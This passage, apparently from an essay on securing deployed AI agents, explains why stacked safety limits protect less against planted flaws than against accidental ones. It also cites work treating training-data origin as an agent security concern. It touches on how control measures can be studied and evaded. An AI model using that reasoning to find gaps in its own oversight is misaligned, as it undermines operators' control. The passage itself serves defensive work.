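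Intent also matters when limits are combined. Suppose two limits each stop 90% of accidental flaws. If they fail independently, only 1% of accidental flaws get past both. That figure doesn't apply to planted flaws, because an attacker can study both limits in advance and look for a flaw that neither stops. Operators who test their limits only against random errors will overestimate their protection against planted flaws.

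Hu and colleagues favour checks on deployed agents, but they still want developers to treat the origin of training data as part of an agent's security. The same approach makes sense for packages. Good limits reduce the amount of software whose origin an operator has to worry about, and the operator should review what remains most carefully, such as the isolation software, the system that issues credentials and the program that checks commands.
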